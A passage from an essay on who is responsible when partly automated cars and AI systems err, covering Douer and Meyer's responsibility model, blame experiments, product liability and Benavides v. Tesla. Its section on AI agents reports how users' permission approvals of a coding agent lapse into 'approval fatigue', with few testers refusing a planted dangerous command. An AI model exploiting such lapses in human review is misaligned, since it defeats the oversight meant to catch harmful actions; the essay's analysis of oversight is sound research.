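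The reports do not record whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars are now fairly old. The finding that partial automation brought no added safety is also weaker than a finding that it caused crashes. It could mean that the system's help and the driver's inattention cancelled each other out, or that both effects were small. Crash-avoidance features that act only in an emergency have a much better record. According to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, from June 2026, front crash prevention halves front-to-rear collisions, while the benefits of more extensive assistance remain unclear. This may be partly because emergency braking does not require the driver to supervise it.

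### Which failures a driver can control

The evidence suggests that supervising drivers can intervene in time in some cases but not others. Their chances depend on how early the failure becomes apparent, how strong a response it requires and whether they are watching.

| Failure | What the driver can notice | The driver's control |
|---|---|---|
| The system reaches a limit and asks the driver to take over well in advance | A clear warning | Real for almost any driver who is awake and sober |
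| The car slowly closes on slower traffic in daylight | A shrinking gap, with time for gentle braking | Real for a driver who is watching |
| The car does not brake for a standing lorry | The lorry is visible early, but the failure shows only when normal braking should have begun | Real for a watchful driver who knows the car may miss it, and mostly nominal for one who waits for the car to brake |
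| The car suddenly steers towards another vehicle, or misses someone hidden until the last moment | Almost nothing until a second or two before impact | Often nominal, even for an attentive driver |

In the last row, the cause of the difficulty matters. Someone driving manually might also hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, so partial automation may have taken no control away from the driver. If the car steers towards a motorcyclist, the system has created a danger that a manual driver would not have faced.

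A driver who could have stopped for the lorry but was not watching is harder to classify. Field studies show that many drivers pay less attention when a system steers for them, but do not show that they are unable to pay more. The Tesla interviews suggest that some drivers can pay more attention, since they reported watching more closely when they trusted the system less. Even so, drivers may find it harder to stay attentive on an empty motorway than in city traffic.

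To find out whether drivers cannot keep watching or choose not to, researchers would have to give them a strong reason to watch throughout long, uneventful journeys, and then see how many still missed a single silent failure. The two simulator experiments could not test this. Each of George and colleagues' trials lasted less than two minutes, and every automated trial included a failure. Wang and colleagues' drivers already knew from practice what a silent failure looked like.

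## How much of the outcome is the user's own doing

A user who can step in may still have little influence on what a system does, because they almost always leave it alone. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure this influence. They use information theory, the mathematics of communication, to express a human's share of causal responsibility as a number between 0 and 1.

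### Entropy and the user's share

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who finds out how a fair coin landed gains one bit of information. In general, learning that something with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so rare events give more information than common ones. Entropy is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability:

H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

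A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits, because its result is much easier to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains on average for someone who already knows Y. Douer and Meyer use it to define the human's share:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

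Z is the action that the human and the machine jointly carry out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is therefore the uncertainty about Z that remains once the machine's state is fully known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human and divide it by the total uncertainty about Z. The human's share is 0 if the machine's state completely determines the action, and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

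If the machine only makes a recommendation (Y) and the human then chooses an action (X), the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X). Suppose a system recommends one of two actions equally often, and the user follows it 95% of the time, whichever action it recommends. Both actions are equally likely overall, so the total uncertainty about the action, H(X), is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty is whether the user will follow it, so H(X | Y) is 0.29 bits. The user's share is therefore 0.29.

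| How often the user follows the system | User's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The user's share of the outcome is larger than the percentage of decisions in which they depart from the advice, because it also reflects how hard those departures are to predict.

### Why a human in the loop may contribute little

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator with separate evidence. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the system is. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the system can each tell targets from other objects. If the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero.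 If they are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate, and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because the operator gains little from following poor advice.

The operator should also rely less on the machine if its designers weighed the seriousness of errors differently from the operator. In one comparison, a large difference in this weighting raised the operator's share in the outcome from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, although the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator.

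The calculation gives the same share whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the power to stop it, as long as there is enough time to decide, yet many policies treat this difference as important. British and American policies on autonomous weapons promise human control or judgement, but this guarantees only that someone has a role. In Roff and Moyes's illustration, a person presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates it. That person is in the loop, but the calculation gives them a share of zero. Douer and Meyer therefore call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading.

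Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give an example from European data protection law, which restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by having an employee make the final decision, but the employee will probably rely on the system's output and contribute very little. Douer and Meyer think that as machines improve, designers will have to choose between removing the human and sacrificing some of the system's performance. A compromise between the two may keep a human involved only to satisfy the rule.

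That choice is less stark when the human can see something the machine cannot. The driver approaching the standing lorry can see it through the windscreen, while the car's sensors may be useless for detecting it. A rational driver would then rely on their own eyes, and their share of the decision to brake could be large. But they would have to know that the car is bad at recognising standing lorries, and that knowledge is an assumption built into the model.

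### What the number leaves out

Entropy measures how predictable an action is, regardless of whether anyone had a good reason for it. A user who ignores the advice and tosses a coin has a share of 1. A user who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0, because the recommendation determines their action. Douer and Meyer assume no random noise inside the combined system, so all the remaining uncertainty must come from the human, and a slip of the hand counts as much as a well-judged correction.

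The formula also does not account for what is at stake. Suppose a car comes up behind other traffic 1,000 times and brakes in half of these cases. The driver intervenes only once, braking for a stationary lorry that the car has missed. The driver's share of the braking decisions is about 0.01, although they prevented the only crash that would have happened. Their share would be the same if they had braked for a shadow.

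The calculation can show that a driver contributed little to the car's behaviour, but not who contributed the rest. It counts everything that follows from the machine's state as the machine's contribution, including the effects of its engineers' decisions and of settings the user chose beforehand. Attributing the rest to the manufacturer therefore requires a further argument.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the calculation works only if the system is stable. The probabilities would change if a driver became more trusting over several months, or if a software update changed how the car brakes. They suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles. They also leave out time pressure, a serious omission for driving, because a driver may know exactly what to do but act half a second too late.

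### Judging a single event

The share is an average over many events, so it cannot determine how responsible someone was for one crash. An older measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, applies to single events. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. If either the driver or the car could have prevented the collision with the lorry by braking, each was already decisive, so N is 0 and both receive the full score of 1. This seems right, but it doesn't help divide responsibility between them.

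Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures of their own for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities a rational person would assign using all the evidence with those they would assign using only the machine's evidence or only their own. The other measures how reasonable the action was, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action:

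reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action)

In the paper's example, a system reports a problem, but the user's own observation strongly suggests that there is none. The probability of a problem is 72% based on the system's report alone, 1% based on the user's observation alone, and 8% based on both. The user supplies 79% of the information. Ignoring the report has an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it, so ignoring it gets the maximum score for reasonableness. If the user ignores the report and there turns out to be a problem, the decision was still reasonable and the user was unlucky.

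The distinction between a bad decision and a bad result is useful, but the exponentials make the reasonableness scores depend on the units used for the payoffs. The choice to act on the report scores almost 0 here, but it would score about 0.2 if all the payoffs were ten times smaller, even though it would be the same choice.

Both measures also start from the information the user had when they acted. A driver who was looking at a phone knew only that the car had given no warning. They contributed none of that information, and not braking was reasonable given what they knew. Their fault was to stop watching. Neither measure captures that fault unless someone applies it to that earlier decision.

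### Why a small share does not settle the blame

If having only a small share in the outcome were an excuse, users could gain that excuse by neglecting their duties. Suppose two employees review the same system's decisions. One checks each case and overrules the system when it is wrong, while the other approves everything without reading it. The second employee has no share in the outcome but is more blameworthy than the first.

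Douer and Meyer partly answer this problem by comparing a user's actual share in the outcome with the share a rational user would have. A careless reviewer has a smaller share than a rational one would. But if a rational reviewer would also have followed the system every time, a share of zero doesn't indicate carelessness, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for trusting the system. The employer might still be to blame for presenting the review as a safeguard.

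Even this comparison is incomplete, because moral responsibility also depends on what the user knew, what they had a duty to do and whether they had a fair chance to do it. Douer and Meyer describe causal responsibility as a primary condition for blame and praise, and they warn against blaming people who contributed very little. But someone who had a duty to act can be blamed for failing to act. The user's causal share is most useful before anything goes wrong, when a designer can use it to find out whether a planned supervisor would make any difference.

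### What users contribute and what they feel

Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played factory quality inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and had to decide whether the item was defective or intact. Defective items were mostly longer than intact ones. A red or green signal showed how an automatic classifier had labelled the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

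The experimenters made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap between the two groups of rectangles. Each student worked with a weak classifier, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87%. The students had 50 practice trials with each before the 50 that counted. Afterwards they rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version with two strong classifiers. One weighted missed defects and false alarms the same way the students' scoring did. The designers had set the other to avoid missing defects almost regardless of false alarms, so it also flagged 65% of intact items.

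| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

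The predictions were fairly accurate except when students with the harder task used a strong classifier that matched their priorities. These students should have almost always followed the classifier, but they overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and just following the signal. Their larger causal share came mostly from mistakes, so a larger share does not necessarily mean better control.

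The students judged their contribution quite well. Across the six groups, average felt contribution correlated at 0.94 with average measured share. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had actually contributed. Most of them were engineering undergraduates doing an abstract task with immediate feedback, which drivers rarely get. The ratings also measured reliance and contribution, not guilt, and someone who felt they contributed little could still feel guilty about the result.

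People who judge someone else's work may see it differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory in Israel where sensors report when any of 30 milk containers is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. A mistaken flush costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary trip to check a container costs 750. But 99.975% of the alerts are correct, so the cheapest policy is to obey every one, even when the operator suspects an error. The operator's calculated share of the outcome is therefore zero.

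The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, a worker obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The operator among them thought the worker bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor and two senior managers held the worker fully responsible. In another, a worker doubted a correct alert and went to check, which delayed production by 15 minutes. Most respondents approved, yet three of the five still considered the worker responsible for the cost of the delay.

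The managers objected that the first worker could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation left out this option. But the system gives about 144 alerts a day, so always calling would mean nearly 4,000 calls for each false alert. Douer and colleagues describe the five people's answers as anecdotal, so the case shows only that people can fully blame a worker whose calculated share is zero.

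### Drone overseers with fewer choices

A larger experiment tested whether people feel less responsible when a system leaves them fewer options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble after 30 seconds. When each video ended, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

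A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one action, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

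Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. But felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options. The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants considered the system's developer, but the one-option and six-option groups did differ in how responsible they considered the system itself.

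Reducing the number of options improved decisions only when a single option was left, and participants then also decided faster. They could still reject that option, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejection was probably a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not solve the drone's problem. They conclude that designers can remove bad options without making users feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

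The last round complicates this conclusion. Nobody could have prevented the crash, but having two plausible buttons still made people feel more responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn designers against exploiting this by adding an option that makes no difference.

Another explanation is that the groups had different experiences before the final crash. People with one option had little chance of going wrong in the first nine rounds, whereas those with more options had probably crashed several drones through their own choices. They may have carried the feeling that crashes were their own doing into the last round. An experiment in which all groups had the same number of earlier crashes could separate these explanations. The participants also had little experience of such work and nothing real at stake, so professional overseers might respond differently.

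### Approving the steps of an AI agent

AI agents, which take many steps on their own to pursue a goal, put ordinary computer users in a similar position. A programming agent might ask its user for permission before it runs a command or deletes a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user then has to act as the safety inspector while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces more material than the user can properly review, and repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

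Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests made by the company's programming agent. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But when the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check. Even so, a user who approves a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones is in much the same position as a driver whose car has always braked automatically before.

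The approval rate also raises a problem with Douer and Meyer's formula, because the user's share depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is whether a command runs, the user's share is 1, because the agent always proposes running it and all the variation comes from the user. If the outcome is which command runs, the user's share is tiny. It would be about 0.02 if the agent chose among 1,000 equally likely commands and the user refused 3% of them at random. The second definition seems more accurate, because the user can only veto the commands the agent chooses.

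Users seem to exercise more judgement over larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents for approval. This fits the argument by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, that people should control agents mainly by setting terms in advance. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She could not approve every reply without losing the benefit of the agent. Instead, she specifies what it may do, what it must keep confidential and when it must consult her, then reviews the results and revises the rules.

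Baum and colleagues hold that someone in this position must answer for what the agent does, even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Having to answer means owing other people an explanation, which is less than deserving blame, so it does not require a large share in each action. A research leader who never saw the agent's tactless reply could still owe its recipient an explanation.

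This is reasonable if the user has a real opportunity to set good terms, but users can become as careless in setting terms as in approving steps. Anthropic reports that almost half of active users of its agent's command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow practically anything. A Level 2 driver can set few terms beyond where and when to use the system.

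## Who is blamed and who pays after a crash

The managers at the cheese factory blamed a worker whose calculated share of the outcome was zero. If people treat drivers of partly automated cars the same way, those drivers will bear more than their share of the responsibility when something goes wrong, as the illusion argument claims. But blame, criminal guilt and payment can fall on different parties. After a crash, the public may blame the driver while the manufacturer pays most of the compensation, and a prosecutor may charge either of them or nobody.

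### When the human and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. Most of the cars had two drivers. The first drove, and the second watched and was supposed to step in if the first made an error. Either could be a human or a machine, so some cars had a human supervising a machine, as at Level 2, and others had the reverse.

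In one kind of crash, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, the only one who had made a mistake. In the first study, making a mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points on a 100-point scale, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In the other kind of crash, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Both had made a mistake, and participants now blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. The size of the difference varied a great deal:

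| Study | Participants compared | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3, a choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4, crashes described in realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5, the same articles, with a nationally representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car or its manufacturer 75.6 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian, but only 59.5 when a human had been supervising, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. This is close to Elish's idea that blaming the operator protects the technology.

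Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient on manufacturers when both the driver and the car have failed, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. The national sample only weakly supports this prediction. For a car with a human supervisor, the results imply a rating of about 66 out of 100 for the machine or its manufacturer and about 70 for the human, so people still place substantial blame on the manufacturer.

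### Blaming a driver who could not react

Those vignettes gave little information about whether the human could have stepped in successfully. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) put that question to 250 people, each of whom read one of five vignettes. In all five, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. One driver had been paying full attention, while the others had been looking for a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

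Participants used 100-point scales to rate the driver's awareness, the driver's ability to avoid the crash, and the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But their ratings of ability had no significant effect on how responsible they considered the driver. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when the driver was less able to intervene.

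These participants recognised that the driver's control was limited and blamed the driver anyway, so teaching the public about attention might have less effect than hoped.

The participants' judgement may have been reasonable, since a driver who decides to read the news is at fault for that decision. But they blamed the daydreamers just as much, which is harder to justify. Most troubling, they held the attentive driver only about 10 points less responsible than the distracted drivers, even though the attentive driver had done everything the manufacturer asked. However, Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal, causal and role responsibility, so some participants may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job.

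The vignettes also make the car look fairly good, because it detected its limits and signalled for help. This may be why the gap between human and machine was so much larger than in Awad and Levine's national sample, where the machine was heading for a pedestrian. The car in the standing lorry case gives no warning, so it is closer to the one in Awad and Levine's vignettes.

Participants' comments suggest that blame depends partly on which factors people consider. Those who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings, including the car's design, held the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less. A trial can focus jurors' attention on such shortcomings for weeks, which a short vignette cannot do.

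### Experiments in which the machine gets more blame

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across different situations, and blamed both more for mistakes in simple situations than in novel or complex ones. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024), by the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson, describes an experiment in which sitting judges from various American states assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded more compensation when the autonomous vehicle had caused the accident.

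Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compare different things. The judges compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a human, while in Awad and Levine's two-mistake crashes, a human and a machine had both failed in the same car. People can judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and still blame it less when a human was there to stop it.

One experiment that Robertson cites does not fit this explanation. The automated system asked the human to take over, but the human made an unspecified error and failed to do so. Participants still blamed the automation more than the human. Robertson suggests that they may have doubted whether anyone can take over at a moment's notice. Perhaps they would have blamed the human more if the error had been listening to a podcast or daydreaming. But that would not explain why participants in Beckers and colleagues' study blamed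 the attentive driver so much.

People often blame a supervising human more than the machine, but the difference may be small. After a real crash, they may also hear false claims about the driver. Awad and Levine recall that after the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence for this.

### Who faces criminal charges

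Criminal law provides the clearest example of unequal treatment. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a county prosecutor investigated the company and cleared it of criminal liability. In 2020, prosecutors charged the car's operator over the death, according to a CNN report cited in *Not in Control, but Liable?*.

The operator was supposed to brake if necessary, but Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking. The operator was prosecuted despite having the least influence over the design.

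This does not make the charge unjust, since an operator who neglects the road may commit a crime even if their employer also made serious mistakes. Prosecuting a company can also be difficult when many employees made the decisions together, because each may have known only part of the danger. A prosecutor's decision not to charge a company is therefore weak evidence that the company did nothing wrong.

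Private drivers face prosecution too. Robertson mentions a Tesla driver who allegedly had Autopilot on when he ran a red light and hit another car, killing the couple inside. She also cites a 2022 report that the US Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into Tesla's claims that its cars could drive themselves, rather than into its responsibility for a particular death.

### How American law divides the cost

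The injured can receive compensation without anyone being guilty of a crime. In the United States, a claim against a driver usually requires negligence, while a claim against a manufacturer usually falls under product liability and requires a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Robertson distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: the product does not match its own specifications, for example because a factory worker fitted a sensor badly.
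- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.
- Warning defect: the instructions or warnings were inadequate, and better ones could have reduced the harm.

If the car that hits the standing lorry is working as designed, it has no manufacturing defect, but it could have a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous. Injured people can therefore bring a product liability claim even when the crash doesn't meet SAE International's narrow definition of "system failure".

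Manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Robertson thinks merely telling Level 2 drivers to stay attentive is probably inadequate, because automation makes it harder to stay attentive. If users are likely to ignore even a good warning, the law may require a safer design instead.

However, a system that some people misuse may still be safer overall. Robertson quotes an example in which 90% of drivers supervise the system well and become 50% safer, while 10% use it badly and become twice as dangerous. If they all drive the same distance, the crash rate compared with ordinary driving is:

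0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

There would be 35% fewer crashes. Robertson thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that was significantly safer overall, though it could still find a warning defect. Manufacturers would have difficulty showing that their systems reduce crashes, since IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents them.

Once a jury has found a defect, it usually has to divide the responsibility. Under the traditional rule, injured people who had been at all negligent could recover nothing. Most states now use comparative fault, in which the jury gives each party a percentage. Suppose the driver who hits the standing lorry suffers a loss of $1 million and sues the manufacturer. The jury finds a design defect, but assigns 60% of the fault to the driver and 40% to the manufacturer. What the driver receives depends on the state:

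| Rule | Driver's compensation |
|---|---|
| The driver's fault reduces the award but never rules it out | $400,000 |
| The driver recovers nothing if more at fault than the manufacturer | $0 |
| The driver recovers only if their own fault was slight | $0 |
| Comparative fault does not apply to strict product liability | $1,000,000 |

The same facts can thus lead to an award of nothing or a million dollars. The rules also serve different purposes. Reducing the award encourages drivers to be careful, but the manufacturer then does not pay the full cost of its defect.

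Juries may also recognise a driver's fault more easily than a manufacturer's, because most jurors know what it is like to drive but few have experience designing driver-monitoring systems. Robertson nevertheless predicted in 2024 that manufacturers would often face primary liability, perhaps reduced for the driver's fault. A Miami jury soon had to decide such a case.

### The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla*

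On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. While calling an airline to book a flight, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 100 km/h, where the limit was 72 km/h, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

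According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla's instructions warned drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane road. The car gave audible warnings when he appeared inattentive. If he ignored them, it switched Autopilot off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the day of the crash, but he could restore Autopilot by putting the car into park and then back into drive.

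Benavides's estate and Angulo sued both McGee and Tesla. McGee settled for an undisclosed sum, and the claims against Tesla went to trial. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and that the car's design was defective in three ways:

- Roads: the car should have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for.
- Attention: the car should have done more to make sure that he was watching. It relied on detecting his hands on the wheel, and one expert said that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.
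- Braking: the car should have braked automatically for the parked SUV.

They also relied on Tesla's publicity. In a 2016 video, which Tesla had staged, the company said that the driver was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode cruise control, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. He drove this route every week and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. On previous drives, the car had stopped at this stop sign only because he braked.

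Tesla also defended the design by the standards of 2019. It said only one other car, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted its driver assistance to particular roads, and only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers. Automatic braking at the time responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, partly because a broader system might brake for hazards that did not exist. The Model S detected the parked SUV, but the software that recognised it was collecting data for future features and could not brake or steer.

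McGee's use of the accelerator is a strong answer to the argument about braking, since he was telling the car to keep going. It is a weaker answer to the arguments that the car should have refused to switch Autopilot on, or should have locked him out after the strikeout earlier that day. In either case he would have had to steer for himself and might have left the phone on the floor. Tesla calls this speculation, and McGee's behaviour makes it hard to be confident. Other manufacturers had made similar choices, which is relevant in Florida law but doesn't show that the choices were good.

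McGee fits the illusion argument poorly. He had received repeated warnings, knew the junction and could easily have avoided the crash. He did not gradually lose concentration while trying to watch an empty road. The case against Tesla is mainly that it kept offering Autopilot to a driver who had shown he would not supervise it, and the people he hit had not agreed to that arrangement.

### How the jury reached $243 million

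In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The total award was $329 million, as Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* records. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* lists the amounts that Tesla has to pay:

| Part of the award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the death of Benavides | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
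| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla's 33% applies only to the compensation. Punitive damages make up about 82% of what it has to pay, and they are the part of the award closest to blame because they are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Tesla's motion cites a Florida precedent under which such damages require reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". But this was a civil trial, so the verdict did not convict Tesla or any of its employees of a crime.

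Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Business groups supported the appeal, saying the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla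 Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The amount Tesla owes could change considerably even if the percentages stand. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes. This cap would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Without any punitive damages, Tesla would owe about $43 million. It also wants the court to reduce the compensation.

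### What the split shows

The percentages reflect the jury's view of fault in one unusual crash. They do not measure how much each party controlled the car, or show whether drivers generally bear too much responsibility. To show that, one would need to know how much responsibility McGee deserved, and 67% does not seem obviously too high for someone who drove through a junction while looking for his phone. It would be a much harsher judgement on an attentive driver who had one second to react.

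The verdict counts against the prediction that juries will clear manufacturers when both the driver and the car have failed. These jurors held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had been speeding and had his foot on the accelerator. But they assigned the driver twice as much of the blame as Tesla, whereas Robertson expected the manufacturer to be primarily liable. An earlier jury cleared Tesla completely in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that crash had been drinking. Two verdicts are too few to establish a pattern.

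The split also affected the plaintiffs more than it affected McGee, because he had already settled and the verdict did not change what he paid. Tesla still had by far the larger known bill, but each percentage point of fault that jurors assigned to McGee instead of Tesla reduced the compensation it owed by $1.29 million. His 67% came to about $86 million, which the two plaintiffs, who had done nothing wrong, could not collect from Tesla and would lose unless his settlement covered it.

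### Cases that end in a settlement

Most similar cases never reach a jury. Before the *Benavides* trial, Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In 2026, it settled at least two other lawsuits over deaths.

One case concerned Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman killed on an Arizona highway in 2023. She had left her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun when a Tesla running Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that federal regulators had found several crashes in which the system had not detected that its cameras' view was impaired, or had not warned the driver early enough to react. That evidence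 is directly relevant to whether a driver had a fair chance to intervene, but the settlement means no jury will weigh it in this case.

The other case resembles that of the standing lorry. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was using Autopilot on a Californian motorway when his Model S hit a fire engine attending an earlier accident. He died, and his brother was seriously injured. The plaintiffs said Tesla's advertising had led Mendoza Martinez to believe the car would drive itself, while Tesla said he had ignored warnings in the manual and the car. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, the judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed the case to go to trial. Tesla settled in September 2026.

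The terms of both settlements are secret, so outsiders cannot infer from them how much responsibility anyone accepted. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. Settlements also make the remaining verdicts less representative, since a manufacturer may settle the cases that worry it most.

### A driver who blamed the car

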